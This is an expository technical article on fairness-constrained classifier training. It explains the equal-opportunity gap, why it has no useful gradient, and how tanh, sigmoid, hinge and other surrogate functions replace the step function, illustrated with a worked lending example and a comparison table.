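# Training Classifiers for Equal Opportunity with Differentiable Surrogates, and What It Costs in Accuracy

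## The equal-opportunity gap and why gradient descent cannot use it

Equality of opportunity is a fairness criterion for classifiers, the statistical models that sort people into those who should get a favourable outcome and those who should not. A classifier satisfies it when people who deserve the favourable outcome receive it at the same rate in every demographic group. For example, creditworthy women should get loans as often as creditworthy men. Computer scientists formulated the criterion in 2016 with areas such as lending and college admission in mind, and many have since tried to build it into the training of a model. Gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot use the criterion directly because it needs quantities that change smoothly, and the criterion counts yes/no decisions. Researchers therefore replace the decisions with smooth functions, and the resulting models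 often lose some predictive accuracy. Most of the literature is about how much accuracy they lose and how far the smooth functions can be trusted as substitutes.

### Scores, labels and the true positive rate

A bank deciding on loan applications has features x for each applicant, such as income, debts and payment history. For past borrowers, it also has the label y, the outcome the model should predict, which is 1 if the borrower repaid (the favourable label) and 0 if the borrower defaulted. The model uses the features to compute a score f(x), a real number that is higher when repayment looks more likely. The bank approves everyone whose score is above a threshold, which is zero unless stated otherwise. The sensitive attribute is the trait, such as sex or race, that defines the groups the bank wants to treat fairly.

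Removing the sensitive attribute from the features does not guarantee a fair classifier, because other features can reveal it. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, mention postal code as a proxy for race. Researchers therefore compare the classifier's decisions across groups.

The true positive rate is the share of people with the favourable label who receive the favourable prediction. If 100 applicants would repay and the bank approves 80 of them, the rate is 0.8. Applicants who would default do not affect this rate. They count towards the false positive rate, which is the share of them that the bank approves.

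*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equality of opportunity as equal true positive rates across groups. In its lending example, people who repay should "have an equal opportunity of getting the loan in the first place", but the criterion does not constrain decisions about people who will default. *CS 294*, a course on fairness in machine learning, calls this "true positive parity" and recommends it where the main harm is wrongly turning people down.

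The equal-opportunity gap, which many papers abbreviate to DEO for "difference of equality of opportunity", measures how far a classifier falls short. For a whole population and two groups A and B it is

DEO(f) = P( f(x) > 0 given y = 1, group A ) − P( f(x) > 0 given y = 1, group B ).

For a sample, write step(s) for the function that equals 1 when s is above zero and 0 otherwise, and let n_A and n_B be the numbers of people *with the favourable label* in each group. Then

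DEO(f) = (1/n_A) Σ step(f(x)) over favourably labelled people in A − (1/n_B) Σ step(f(x)) over favourably labelled people in B.

The gap is positive when the classifier favours group A and negative when it favours group B. A gap of exactly zero is rarely practical, so *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) accepts a classifier as fair if the absolute value of the gap is below a chosen tolerance.

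A small example will serve from here on. Eight applicants would repay their loans, four in each group, and a model has given them these scores:

| Group | Scores of the qualified applicants | Approved | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.0, 0.2, −0.5 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.6, 0.1, −0.2, −1.0 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |

The gap is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.

### Neighbouring criteria and inconsistent notation

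Demographic parity is an older and simpler requirement that the same share of applicants in each group get the favourable prediction, whatever their labels. The demographic-parity gap (DDP) is the difference between those shares. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could meet the requirement by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match. They also point out that it rules out even a perfect classifier whenever the groups repay at different rates. Equality of opportunity always permits a perfect classifier, whose true positive rate is 1 in every group. Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in the same paper, is stricter because it also requires equal false positive rates.

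DEO stands for different quantities in different papers, so anyone comparing numbers has to check which one each paper reports. *De-biased Representation Learning for Fairness with Unreliable Labels* (2022) uses it for the absolute value of the gap defined above. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) uses it for the difference of equalized *odds*, which it splits into DEO1, the gap among people with the favourable label, and DEO2, the gap among the rest. Only DEO1 is comparable with the equal-opportunity gap.

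The coding of the label causes a less visible mismatch. In criminal-justice data, "positive" commonly means that the person reoffended, which is the unfavourable label. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) defines equal opportunity as equal false negative rates and applies it to data of this kind. In a loan setting, that definition agrees with the one above, because the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate. But when reoffending is the positive class, a false negative is a reoffender whom the model rates as low risk, so the criterion compares the treatment of people who did reoffend. Protecting people who did not reoffend would require equalising the false *positive* rates instead.

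A group's true positive rate should be divided by the number of favourably labelled people in that group, but two papers print formulas with other denominators. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the hyperbolic tangent as a stand-in for the yes/no decision, gives a sample formula that adds up approvals among favourably labelled people but divides by the size of the whole group. *Scalable Pareto Front Approximation for Deep Multi-Objective Learning* (Ruchte and Grabocka, 2021) divides both groups' sums by the size of the whole dataset. Neither formula gives a difference of true positive rates. Suppose group A has 8 applicants and group B has 16, with four qualified people in each, and the bank approves two of the four in both. The true positive rates are equal at 0.5, yet dividing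 by group size gives 2/8 − 2/16 = 0.125. Dividing by the size of the dataset also goes wrong when one group contains more qualified people than the other. These may be misprints that do not appear in the papers' code, but training a model on either formula would minimise the wrong quantity.

Two rates can be compared by subtraction or by division, and the choice affects how large the gap looks. Yeh and colleagues give the case of a model that wrongly marks 2% of Black and 1% of White defendants as high risk. The difference is only 0.01, but Black defendants face the error twice as often. Their ratio measure divides the difference by the larger of the two rates, so the same difference counts for more when both rates are low. In the lending example, the measure is 0.25/0.75, or one third, for the true positive rates and 0.25/0.50, or one half, for the false negative rates, although the difference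 is 0.25 in both cases. Yeh and colleagues prefer the ratio unless the application gives a reason against it. They also asked five teams that had trained models with one of the two measures why they chose it, and all five had used the difference because earlier papers had. Most work on differentiable surrogates also uses the difference.

### Why the gap has no useful gradient

Gradient descent improves a model in many small steps. At each step, the computer calculates, for each parameter, how fast the training objective would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. These rates make up the gradient. The computer then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the objective.

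The gap of 0.25 changes only when a score crosses zero. The natural way to close it is to raise the score of the group B applicant at −0.2. At −0.1 or −0.01, the bank still refuses the loan and the gap stays at 0.25. At 0.01, the bank approves the loan, group B's rate jumps to 0.75, and the gap vanishes. Lowering the score of the group B applicant at 0.1 to 0.01 has no effect, but lowering it to just below zero cuts group B's rate to 0.25 and doubles the gap to 0.50. A small enough change to any of the eight current scores therefore leaves the gap unchanged.

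By the chain rule, the slope of the gap with respect to a parameter is a weighted sum over the qualified applicants. Each term is the slope of the step function at the applicant's score times the slope of the score with respect to the parameter. The step function is flat on both sides of the threshold, so every term is 0 and the sum is 0 unless a score is exactly at the threshold. There the step function jumps and has no slope. Padh and colleagues therefore identify the step function as the main problem with using the gap directly in training.

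Suppose the bank adds the gap to its training objective, multiplied by a penalty weight λ that sets how much fairness counts. The added term has a gradient of zero, so training takes the same steps whether λ is 0, 1 or 1,000, and the bank gets the model it would have trained without the penalty.

Accuracy has the same problem because it is also a count of right and wrong decisions. The long-standing solution in machine learning is to train on a smooth loss instead. Under the usual choice, cross-entropy, a qualified applicant with score s contributes log(1 + e^(−s)). Moving the applicant's score from −0.2 to −0.1 lowers this from about 0.80 to 0.74 even though the bank's decision stays the same, so gradient descent has a nonzero gradient to follow. The surrogates in the next section similarly make the gap usable for gradient descent.

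More data would not help. With thousands of applicants the jumps become small, and over an entire population the gap may even vary smoothly. If many people have scores near zero, raising all scores slightly will move some of them across the threshold, and how many depends on how densely scores cluster there. But the computer calculates the gradient by adding up the slopes for individual applicants, and each of those is zero no matter how many applicants there are, so the gradient does not reflect that density.

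The sign of the gap causes a smaller problem. Minimising the signed gap would push it past zero towards −1, where the classifier discriminates against the other group, so it is common to minimise the absolute value instead. The absolute value has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to +1, even after a smooth function replaces the step function. Near perfect fairness, a training step of fixed size can therefore overshoot zero and bounce from one side to the other. Squaring the gap removes the kink but makes the gradient very weak when the gap is already small.

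### Three benchmark datasets

Most experiments in this field use a few public datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than two hundred datasets in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* and found that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit were the most popular, but doubted that the three were suitable as general benchmarks. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) still uses all three, along with one medical dataset. For the tanh surrogate, the relevant datasets are the three that Ruchte and Grabocka used together: Adult, COMPAS and Default of Credit Card Clients, a larger credit dataset from Taiwan.

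| | Adult | COMPAS | Default of Credit Card Clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: predict whether | a person earns over $50,000 a year | police rearrest a defendant within two years | a customer defaults next month |
| Records (after cleaning) | 48,842 (45,222) | 7,214 (6,172) | 30,000 |
| Favourable label | income over $50,000 | no rearrest | no default |
| Usual sensitive attribute | sex; also race | race; also sex | sex |
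| Share with favourable label | 24.8% | 54.5% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy of the best constant classifier | 75.2% | 54.5% | 77.9% |

The sizes come from Le Quy and colleagues, and the last two rows follow from the class ratios they report. Adult is an extract from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey (*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, 2021). Men make up two thirds of it and outnumber women among the high earners. COMPAS is named after risk-assessment software that US courts use. The news organisation ProPublica published the data in 2016, using 2013 and 2014 records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. About half of the defendants are Black and a third are White, and Black defendants have a higher rearrest rate than White defendants. In the 2005 Taiwanese data, 24.2% of the men and 20.8% of the women default.

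Le Quy and colleagues list rearrest as the positive class in COMPAS and default as the positive class in the credit data, both coded 1. A researcher who conditions on y = 1 without swapping the labels will therefore measure the gap among rearrested people or defaulters. Versions of the data also vary slightly. Padh and colleagues count 6,167 records in COMPAS, five fewer than Le Quy and colleagues have after cleaning.

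The bottom row of the table shows a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction. Its gap is zero because both true positive rates are 1 if it approves everybody and 0 if it refuses everybody. Such a classifier is useless, yet on Adult a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right three times out of four, and on the credit data a model that never predicts default is right 77.9% of the time. Any accuracy figure for a "fair" model on these datasets should be compared with these baselines.

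### Accuracy cost and the Pareto front

The accuracy cost of a fairness method is the accuracy of the unconstrained model minus that of the model trained for fairness, on the same test data. In an invented example, if an ordinary model reaches 85% on Adult and a fairer one reaches 83%, the accuracy cost is two percentage points. The constant classifier would lose 9.8 points and have a gap of exactly zero, so no sensible method should lose more than that. The range between the ordinary model and the constant classifier is narrower on the credit data. If the ordinary model there reached 82%, a fair model that lost four points would be barely more accurate than the constant classifier.

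A loss of accuracy is hard to judge without knowing the resulting gap, and most methods have a setting that trades accuracy for a smaller gap. Researchers therefore compare sets of models. One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and fairness and strictly better on one of them. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates. Suppose three models have accuracies of 85%, 83% and 82%, with gaps of 0.12, 0.04 and 0.06. The second dominates the third, so the third is not on the front. The first and second are both on it, and the choice between them depends on how much accuracy one would give up for a smaller gap. The constant classifier is usually on the front too, at its far end, because its gap is zero and only a more accurate model with a zero gap could dominate it.

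### Fairness before, during and after training

Padh et al. and Lohaus et al. sort fairness methods by when they intervene. Pre-processing changes the data before training, by altering labels or the way features represent people, in the hope that an ordinary model trained on the result will be fair. In-processing changes training, typically by adding a penalty or a constraint on the gap. Post-processing adjusts how the trained model's scores are used, without changing the model.

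Hardt and colleagues took the last route and set a different threshold for each group. In the lending example, the bank could keep the threshold of zero for group A and lower it to −0.3 for group B. The applicant at −0.2 would then get a loan, and both rates would be 0.75, which closes the gap. Accuracy would probably fall, because the bank would also approve any future defaulters in group B with scores between −0.3 and zero. Alternatively, the bank could raise the threshold for group A to 0.5, which refuses the qualified applicant at 0.2 and leaves both rates at 0.50. Both changes satisfy the criterion equally well, although the second helps nobody in group B.

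Post-processing needs no gradient, because one can try different thresholds and count the outcomes. But it requires the bank to know each applicant's group when it decides, and to give applicants with the same score different decisions depending on their group. A group-blind classifier cannot do this, because it does not see the sensitive attribute when it decides. In-processing can produce a group-blind classifier, since it needs the sensitive attribute only for the training data. But if training uses gradient descent, it needs a function with a usable slope in place of the step function.

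## How the tanh surrogate and its alternatives replace the yes/no decision

Nearly all methods that train on the gap follow one recipe. They keep the formula for the gap and swap the step function for another function g of the score:

DEO_g(f) = (1/n_A) Σ g(f(x)) over favourably labelled people in A − (1/n_B) Σ g(f(x)) over favourably labelled people in B.

The function g is the surrogate. Bendekgey and Sudderth, in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, write the recipe in this general form and require only that g be continuous and never fall as the score rises. Unlike the step function, g slopes upward at some scores, so some applicants' terms in the gradient are now nonzero.

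The swap introduces a surrogate error, equal to the true gap minus DEO_g. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) breaks this error down person by person for demographic parity, and the same algebra works for equal opportunity. Each qualified applicant with score s contributes step(s) − g(s), divided by the number of qualified people in their group. The surrogate error is group A's total minus group B's. Large individual errors therefore cancel if their average is the same in both groups, while smaller ones can make DEO_g misleading if they are concentrated in one group.

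### The tanh surrogate

Padh and colleagues chose the function

g(s) = tanh(c · max(0, s)),

where the sharpness constant c is a positive number. They called it the hyperbolic tangent relaxation and set c to 3.

The inner part, max(0, s), turns every negative score into 0 and leaves positive scores unchanged. The constant c scales the result, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)), maps it to the range from 0 to 1. A refused applicant contributes exactly 0, as under the step function, while an approved applicant contributes between 0 and 1, depending on how far the score is above the threshold.

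As c grows, the surrogate approaches the step function at every score. For any s above zero, tanh(c·s) approaches 1, and for any s at or below zero, the surrogate is 0 whatever c is. The shortfall for an approved applicant is 1 − tanh(c·s) = 2/(e^(2cs) + 1), which drops below 0.01 once c·s exceeds about 2.65. To count as almost fully approved, an applicant therefore needs a score of about 2.65 when c = 1, 0.88 when c = 3, and 0.26 when c = 10.

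The surrogate depends only on the product of c and the score, so the effect of a given c depends on the scale of the model's scores. If one network's scores are ten times as large as another's, their decisions and true gaps can be identical, but c = 3 in the first works like c = 30 in the second.

In the lending example, the qualified applicants contribute the following amounts:

| Applicant | Score | Step function | tanh, c = 1 | tanh, c = 3 | tanh, c = 10 |
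|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| A | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, A | | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Average, B | | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Gap | | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

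The surrogate understates both approval rates because no approved applicant can contribute more than 1. It overstates the gap here because the approved applicants in group B are closer to the threshold and so contribute less. If the borderline approvals were in group A, it would understate the gap.

Raising c from 1 to 3 halves the error in group A's rate and nearly halves it in group B's, but the gap between the rates stays at 0.32 because both rise by about 0.15. The surrogate gap settles at the true value only when c is large enough to count even the applicant at 0.1 as approved, and at c = 30 it is 0.25.

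### Which applicants the gradient reaches

The slope of the tanh surrogate is

g′(s) = c(1 − tanh²(c·s)) for s above zero, and g′(s) = 0 for s below zero.

For the five approved applicants, this gives:

| Score | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (B) | 0.99 | 2.75 | 4.20 |
| 0.2 (A) | 0.96 | 2.13 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 (B) | 0.71 | 0.31 | below 0.001 |
| 1.0 (A) | 0.42 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
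| 2.0 (A) | 0.07 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

A larger c brings the surrogate closer to the step function but concentrates the slope in a narrow strip above the threshold. All five approved applicants influence training at c = 1, but only two do at c = 10. This matters most when training uses small batches. Ruchte and Grabocka train on batches of 256 records, which on Adult contain about 63 high earners on average. With a large c, only the high earners whom the model approves by a narrow margin affect the fairness term.

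The area under g′ is exactly 1, so the average slope within a group estimates how densely its scores cluster just above the threshold. The gradient of the true gap does not provide this information.

Because the slope is zero below the threshold, the fairness term acts directly only on people whom the bank already approves. Group A has the higher rate in the example, so reducing the surrogate means lowering scores in A and raising them in B. The natural remedy is to approve the group B applicant at −0.2, but the fairness term does not directly raise that applicant's score. With c = 3, it raises the group B applicant at 0.1, which shrinks the surrogate without changing any decision, and it lowers the group A applicant at 0.2. If that applicant's score falls below zero, the true gap closes, but only because the bank now refuses another qualified person.

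The refused applicant may still benefit indirectly. All scores depend on the same parameters, so a change that raises the score of one applicant in group B can also raise the scores of others with similar features. Cross-entropy, the ordinary loss, also pushes up the score of any qualified applicant, with a slope of magnitude about 0.55 at a score of −0.2, but it does so equally for both groups. The part of the objective that depends on group membership has no direct effect on the scores of qualified people whom the model refuses, although they are the ones harmed by a lower true positive rate.

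Borderline approvals also carry little weight. With c = 3, the applicant at 0.1 contributes 0.29 and the applicant at 2.0 contributes 1, although both receive the same loan. Training therefore equalises something closer to approval weighted by confidence than to approval itself.

The surrogate is differentiable everywhere except at the threshold of zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to c. The missing slope is not a problem in itself, because a score rarely lands exactly on zero. The jump causes more trouble, because an applicant whose score rises from just below zero to just above it goes from having no influence on the fairness gradient to having the largest possible influence. A larger c makes the jump bigger.

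### The link to the sigmoid

The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is the S-shaped function that turns scores into probabilities in logistic regression and in many neural networks. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The hyperbolic tangent is the same curve on a different scale:

tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1.

For an approved applicant, the tanh surrogate equals 2σ(2cs) − 1. With c = 3, this is the upper half of a sigmoid of sharpness 6, stretched to cover the range from 0 to 1. The surrogate is 0 for every rejected applicant.

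The tanh surrogate differs from a sigmoid because it uses max(0, s). Without that function, tanh(c·s) approaches −1 for refused applicants and 1 for approved ones, so the difference between the groups approaches twice the true gap. Rescaling to ½·tanh(c·s) + ½ corrects this, but that expression is exactly σ(2cs), a plain sigmoid with no flat part and no kink.

Papers describe the tanh surrogate differently. *APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) compares its own training method with that of Padh et al., and says that Padh et al.'s method uses tanh(5(x − τ))/2 + 0.5, where τ is the decision threshold. This function equals σ(10(x − τ)). Unlike tanh(c·max(0, s)), it has a slope on both sides of the threshold, so training can also adjust the scores of qualified people whom the model narrowly refuses. If the description matches the software, some results that papers report for the tanh surrogate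 are results for a sharp sigmoid.

### Sign, normalisation and sigmoid outputs

Padh et al. and Ruchte and Grabocka both write the surrogate gap as one group's sum minus the other's, with no absolute value. As with the true gap, minimising the signed version would go past equality and discriminate against the first group. If the model already favours the second group when training starts, the fairness term makes the discrimination worse from the first step.

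The software may well handle this correctly. Mondal and colleagues write the loss of Padh et al. as |TPR₀ − TPR₁|, the absolute difference between the two true positive rates. Ruchte and Grabocka define every objective in their general method as positive, and a signed gap would break that definition. A signed term is not always a mistake, and Bendekgey and Sudderth use one on purpose. They order the groups so that the gap is positive at the start, then raise the penalty weight only until the true gap is within the tolerance. The mistake would be to minimise the signed term without watching the true gap.

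Ruchte and Grabocka's formula, which they use with c = 1, has a separate normalisation problem. It divides both sums by the size of the whole sample, so it compares numbers of approved people rather than approval rates. Suppose a sample of 200 people includes 100 qualified people in group A and 20 in group B, and the bank approves 80% of each, all with scores high enough to count fully. The true gap is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, but the formula as printed gives 80/200 − 16/200 = 0.32.

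Training would then penalize a gap that does not exist. To bring the formula to zero, the bank must approve the same number of qualified people from each group, and group B has only 20. It could approve 20 of the 100 in group A and all 20 in group B, for true positive rates of 0.2 and 1.0. The formula would then give 0, although the true gap would be −0.8. The Adult dataset has this kind of imbalance because its high earners include more men than women.

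The last problem is the surrogate's input. The network of Padh et al. ends in a sigmoid, so it outputs a probability p between 0 and 1, and the natural threshold is 0.5 rather than zero. If p goes straight into tanh(c·max(0, p)), the max has no effect, because no probability is negative. Refused applicants then contribute almost as much as approved ones. After a sigmoid, the eight scores in the example become probabilities between 0.27 and 0.88. The true gap is still 0.25, but the surrogate gives 0.11 at c = 1, 0.07 at c = 3 and 0.002 at c = 10. Increasing c makes the estimate worse, because everyone comes to count as approved and the surrogate tends to zero for any classifier.

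One remedy is to apply the surrogate to the raw score, before the final sigmoid. Another is to subtract the threshold from the probability before applying the surrogate. Mondal and colleagues do this with τ = 0.5, and their version of the function gives 0.22 in the example. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, also subtract the threshold before they apply any surrogate.

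Subtracting a threshold of 0.5 from the predicted probability leaves an input between −0.5 and 0.5. The tanh surrogate with c = 3 then reaches at most tanh(1.5), or about 0.91, even for an applicant whom the model is certain to approve. An ordinary sigmoid is much worse because it only rises from 0.38 to 0.62 over that range. Its surrogate gap cannot exceed 0.25 even if the bank approves all of one group and none of the other. Khatti and colleagues recommend multiplying the input by a constant α, and use 50 in their experiments. This is less extreme than it looks because, near the threshold, a probability changes only a quarter as fast as the raw score behind it. Multiplying the probability by 50 is therefore like multiplying the raw score by about 12.5.

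### Surrogates that grow without limit

The oldest and simplest surrogates have no upper bound. The *linear* surrogate is g(s) = s, which turns the gap into the difference between the groups' average scores. In the example, the averages are 0.675 and −0.125, so the surrogate gap is 0.80.

Many papers present the same surrogate as a limit on the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the score. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Khatti and colleagues show that the two versions differ only by a constant factor. If group A is coded 1 and group B is coded 0, the covariance among the qualified applicants is n_A·n_B/(n_A + n_B)² times the linear gap. In this example, the covariance is 16/64 × 0.80 = 0.20.

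The linear surrogate has the same slope for every applicant, including those refused, and is easy to optimise. But average scores can match while approval rates differ. If the score of the group B applicant at 0.6 rose to 3.8, the linear gap would vanish but the true gap would still be 0.25. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, construct two small datasets where the surrogate and the true gap disagree. In one, the linear surrogate is 0 but approval rates differ by 0.25. In the other, approval rates are equal but the surrogate is 0.5.

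A second option is g(s) = max(0, s), known in neural-network research as the *ReLU*. It is the tanh surrogate without the outer tanh, which levels off at high scores. Just above the threshold, tanh(c·s) is almost equal to c·s, so the two surrogates differ there by roughly a factor of c. At higher scores the ReLU keeps growing, so the group A applicant at 2.0 counts twenty times as much as the group B applicant at 0.1. The surrogate gap in the example is 0.63.

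The ReLU was introduced to the field to measure mistakes, but whether it does so depends on how the label is coded. Bendekgey and Sudderth define the gap over people with label 0, for whom a positive score is an error and max(0, s) measures how serious the error is. Among people with label 1, a positive score is correct, so the function that measures mistakes is min(0, s). This function would act only on refused applicants, and so would help exactly those whom the ReLU and the tanh surrogate leave out. In the example, it gives 0.18. A researcher who conditions on label 1 but copies max(0, s) from a paper that conditions on label 0 therefore gets a surrogate that acts on accepted applicants instead of refused ones.

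The ReLU also has a kink at zero, which can slow training. In Bendekgey and Sudderth's experiments, optimisation took about ten times as long to converge with non-smooth surrogates as with a smooth alternative.

The *hinge* surrogate, g(s) = max(0, 1 + s), moves the kink to −1. It is at or above the step function at every score, so its average over a group is an upper bound on the group's approval rate. The ordinary recipe does not give an upper bound on the gap, however, because it subtracts group B's average, which can be an overestimate. In the example, the hinge gives 0.80, the same as the linear surrogate, because no score is below −1. The hinge therefore adds 1 to every score, and the added 1s cancel when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

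Zhang and colleagues solve this by rewriting the gap. Group B's approval rate is one minus its refusal rate, so for scores other than exactly zero

gap = (approval rate in A) + (refusal rate in B) − 1.

In the example this is 0.75 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.25. Only a constant is now subtracted, so replacing both rates with hinge functions gives a true upper bound that is also a *convex* function of the scores. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so any local minimum that gradient descent finds is also the global minimum. The original difference is not convex under any nonlinear convex surrogate, because subtracting a bowl-shaped function adds a dome-shaped one. Convexity carries over to the training problem when the model's scores are linear in its parameters, as in logistic regression, but not when the model is a deep network.

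An upper bound alone does not prevent discrimination in the other direction, so Zhang and colleagues add a lower bound. For this they use a *concave* (dome-shaped) function such as min(1, s), the mirror image of the hinge. The two bounds can be far apart. In the example, the true gap is 0.25, but the bounds are −0.45 and 1.80, even though no gap can exceed 1.

The *log-sigmoid* surrogate, g(s) = −log σ(−s) = log(1 + e^s), is a smooth approximation of the ReLU. It is close to zero for very negative scores and close to s for very positive ones. Its gap in the example is 0.50. Bendekgey and Sudderth favour it because it has the same form as the cross-entropy loss for a person with label 0. When they define the gap over such people, the fairness term merges with the ordinary loss.

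For people with label 1, the mirrored function g(s) = log σ(s) has the same property, since its negative is their cross-entropy loss. Adding the signed gap with penalty weight λ therefore only changes each qualified applicant's weight in training. If qualified people in groups A and B make up shares p_A and p_B of the data, their weights become 1 − λ/p_A and 1 + λ/p_B. With shares of 20% and 10% and λ = 0.05, the weights are 0.75 in A and 1.5 in B. The mirrored surrogate gives a gap of 0.30 in the example. Its effect is strongest on qualified applicants with very low scores, on whom the tanh surrogate has no effect.

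Bendekgey and Sudderth propose a second version, which uses the rewritten gap with its sum of two rates. Dividing the log-sigmoid by log 2 raises it to 1 at the threshold, so it is never below the step function. The result is a smooth, convex but loose upper bound, which equals 1.85 in the example.

### Surrogates that level off

An applicant with a very high score adds a very large amount to any unbounded surrogate, although the bank can approve the loan only once. Yao and colleagues found that such extreme scores are common. In their test data, 7.6% of the people in Adult and 5.1% in COMPAS were unusually far from the threshold, and nearly all of them had positive predictions. A bounded surrogate caps how much each person can add, but it cannot be convex, because a convex curve that rises anywhere must keep rising at least as steeply. The tanh surrogate is one of several bounded functions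 that people have tried.

The most familiar surrogate is the plain *sigmoid*, g(s) = σ(s). Its slope, σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), peaks at 0.25 at the threshold and falls off equally on both sides. The refused group B applicant at −0.2 has almost the maximum slope, so the fairness term pushes this applicant's score up. The plain sigmoid's weakness is that it rises gently, so the approved applicant at 0.1 gets 0.52 and the refused applicant at −0.2 gets 0.45, nearly the same value for opposite decisions. The surrogate gap in the example is only 0.16. Because σ(−s) = 1 − σ(s), the ordinary difference and the rewritten sum give the same training objective.

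Yao and colleagues therefore use σ(w·s), which they call the *general sigmoid*, with an adjustable sharpness w. At w = 10, the value in the example is 0.26, closer to the true value than any tanh value in the table. As with c, a larger w concentrates the slope near a score of zero. At a score of 0.5, the slope is 0.24 for w = 1, 0.07 for w = 10 and less than a billionth for w = 50. Yao and colleagues warn that this makes training harder if w is too large. Khatti and colleagues report no such difficulty with their algorithm and got better results with larger multipliers, but they apply these to probabilities, where the same number gives a gentler curve.

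Khatti and colleagues prefer a *smoothed step* to the sigmoid. It starts from a ramp that is 0 up to −0.5, rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.5, and stays there:

ramp(s) = min( max(0, s + 0.5), 1 ).

The ramp has two kinks. To round them off, they replace each max(z, 0) with ½(z + √(z² + μ)), where μ is a small positive number. The full function is

u(s) = ½( s + ½ + √((s + ½)² + μ) ),

g(s) = 1 − ½( 1 − u(s) + √((1 − u(s))² + μ) ).

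A smaller μ keeps the curve closer to the ramp. With μ close to zero, the value in the example is 0.20. Multiplying the score by α sharpens the function, as it does for the sigmoid. Far from the threshold, the slope shrinks with the inverse square of the distance, much more slowly than the sigmoid's slope, which shrinks exponentially. Distant applicants therefore keep a little more influence.

The ramp also suits networks that produce probabilities. If the input is p − 0.5, the unsharpened ramp returns p, so the surrogate gap is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. This helps explain why Khatti and colleagues found that the unscaled smoothed step came close to their target fairness level, while the unscaled sigmoid fell well short.

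The surrogate of Mondal and colleagues, which they call *continuous conditional response*, is the ramp without the smoothing and with an adjustable width. For a threshold τ and a half-width γ,

g(x) = 0 if x ≤ τ − γ,

g(x) = (x − τ + γ)/(2γ) if x is between τ − γ and τ + γ,

g(x) = 1 if x ≥ τ + γ.

With τ = 0 and γ = 0.5, it is identical to the ramp above. Its slope is 1/(2γ) inside the band and exactly 0 outside. Mondal and colleagues introduced it because the slope of the tanh function is large near the threshold and soon fades, which they say can make training unstable or leave it without a signal. The constant slope removes the peak but does not prevent the fading, since its slope outside the band is zero, while that of a tanh or sigmoid function is small but not zero. With γ = 0.5, the applicants at 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2 are inside the band, and the applicant at −0.5 is exactly on its edge.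 The others are outside it, where the slope is 0.

*Kernel density estimation*, which Cho and colleagues brought to fair classification in 2020, also fits the general recipe. It places a small bell curve of width h on each person's score and adds the curves up to get a smooth picture of how a group's scores are distributed. The estimated approval rate is the share of the area above the threshold, which is zero. The part of one person's bell curve above zero is Φ(s/h), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped function from 0 to 1. The estimated rate is therefore the average of Φ(s/h) over the group, so g(s) = Φ(s/h) and 1/h acts as the sharpness. With h = 0.5, the value in the example is 0.24.

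The slope of any bounded surrogate that rises from 0 to 1 acts as a kernel, so choosing a surrogate amounts to choosing how to estimate the density of scores at the threshold. The sigmoid and the bell curve use people on both sides of the threshold, while the tanh surrogate uses only those above it.

### The surrogates side by side

The table gives the shape of each function g and the values it produces in the lending example under the ordinary difference formula. These values depend on the scale of the scores and on the eight invented applicants, so they illustrate how the functions work but cannot be used to rank them. For example, multiplying all eight scores by ten would raise the linear value from 0.80 to 8.0 without changing any decision.

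| Surrogate | g(s) | Bounded? | Convex? | Slope far above the threshold | Slope far below | Value when the true gap is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (covariance) | s | No | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | max(0, s) | Only below | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + s) | Only below | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + e^s) | Only below | Yes | Approaches 1 | Approaches 0 | 0.50 |
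| Tanh | tanh(c·max(0, s)) | Yes | No | Approaches 0 | 0 | 0.32 (c = 3) |
| Sigmoid | σ(s) | Yes | No | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 | 0.16 |
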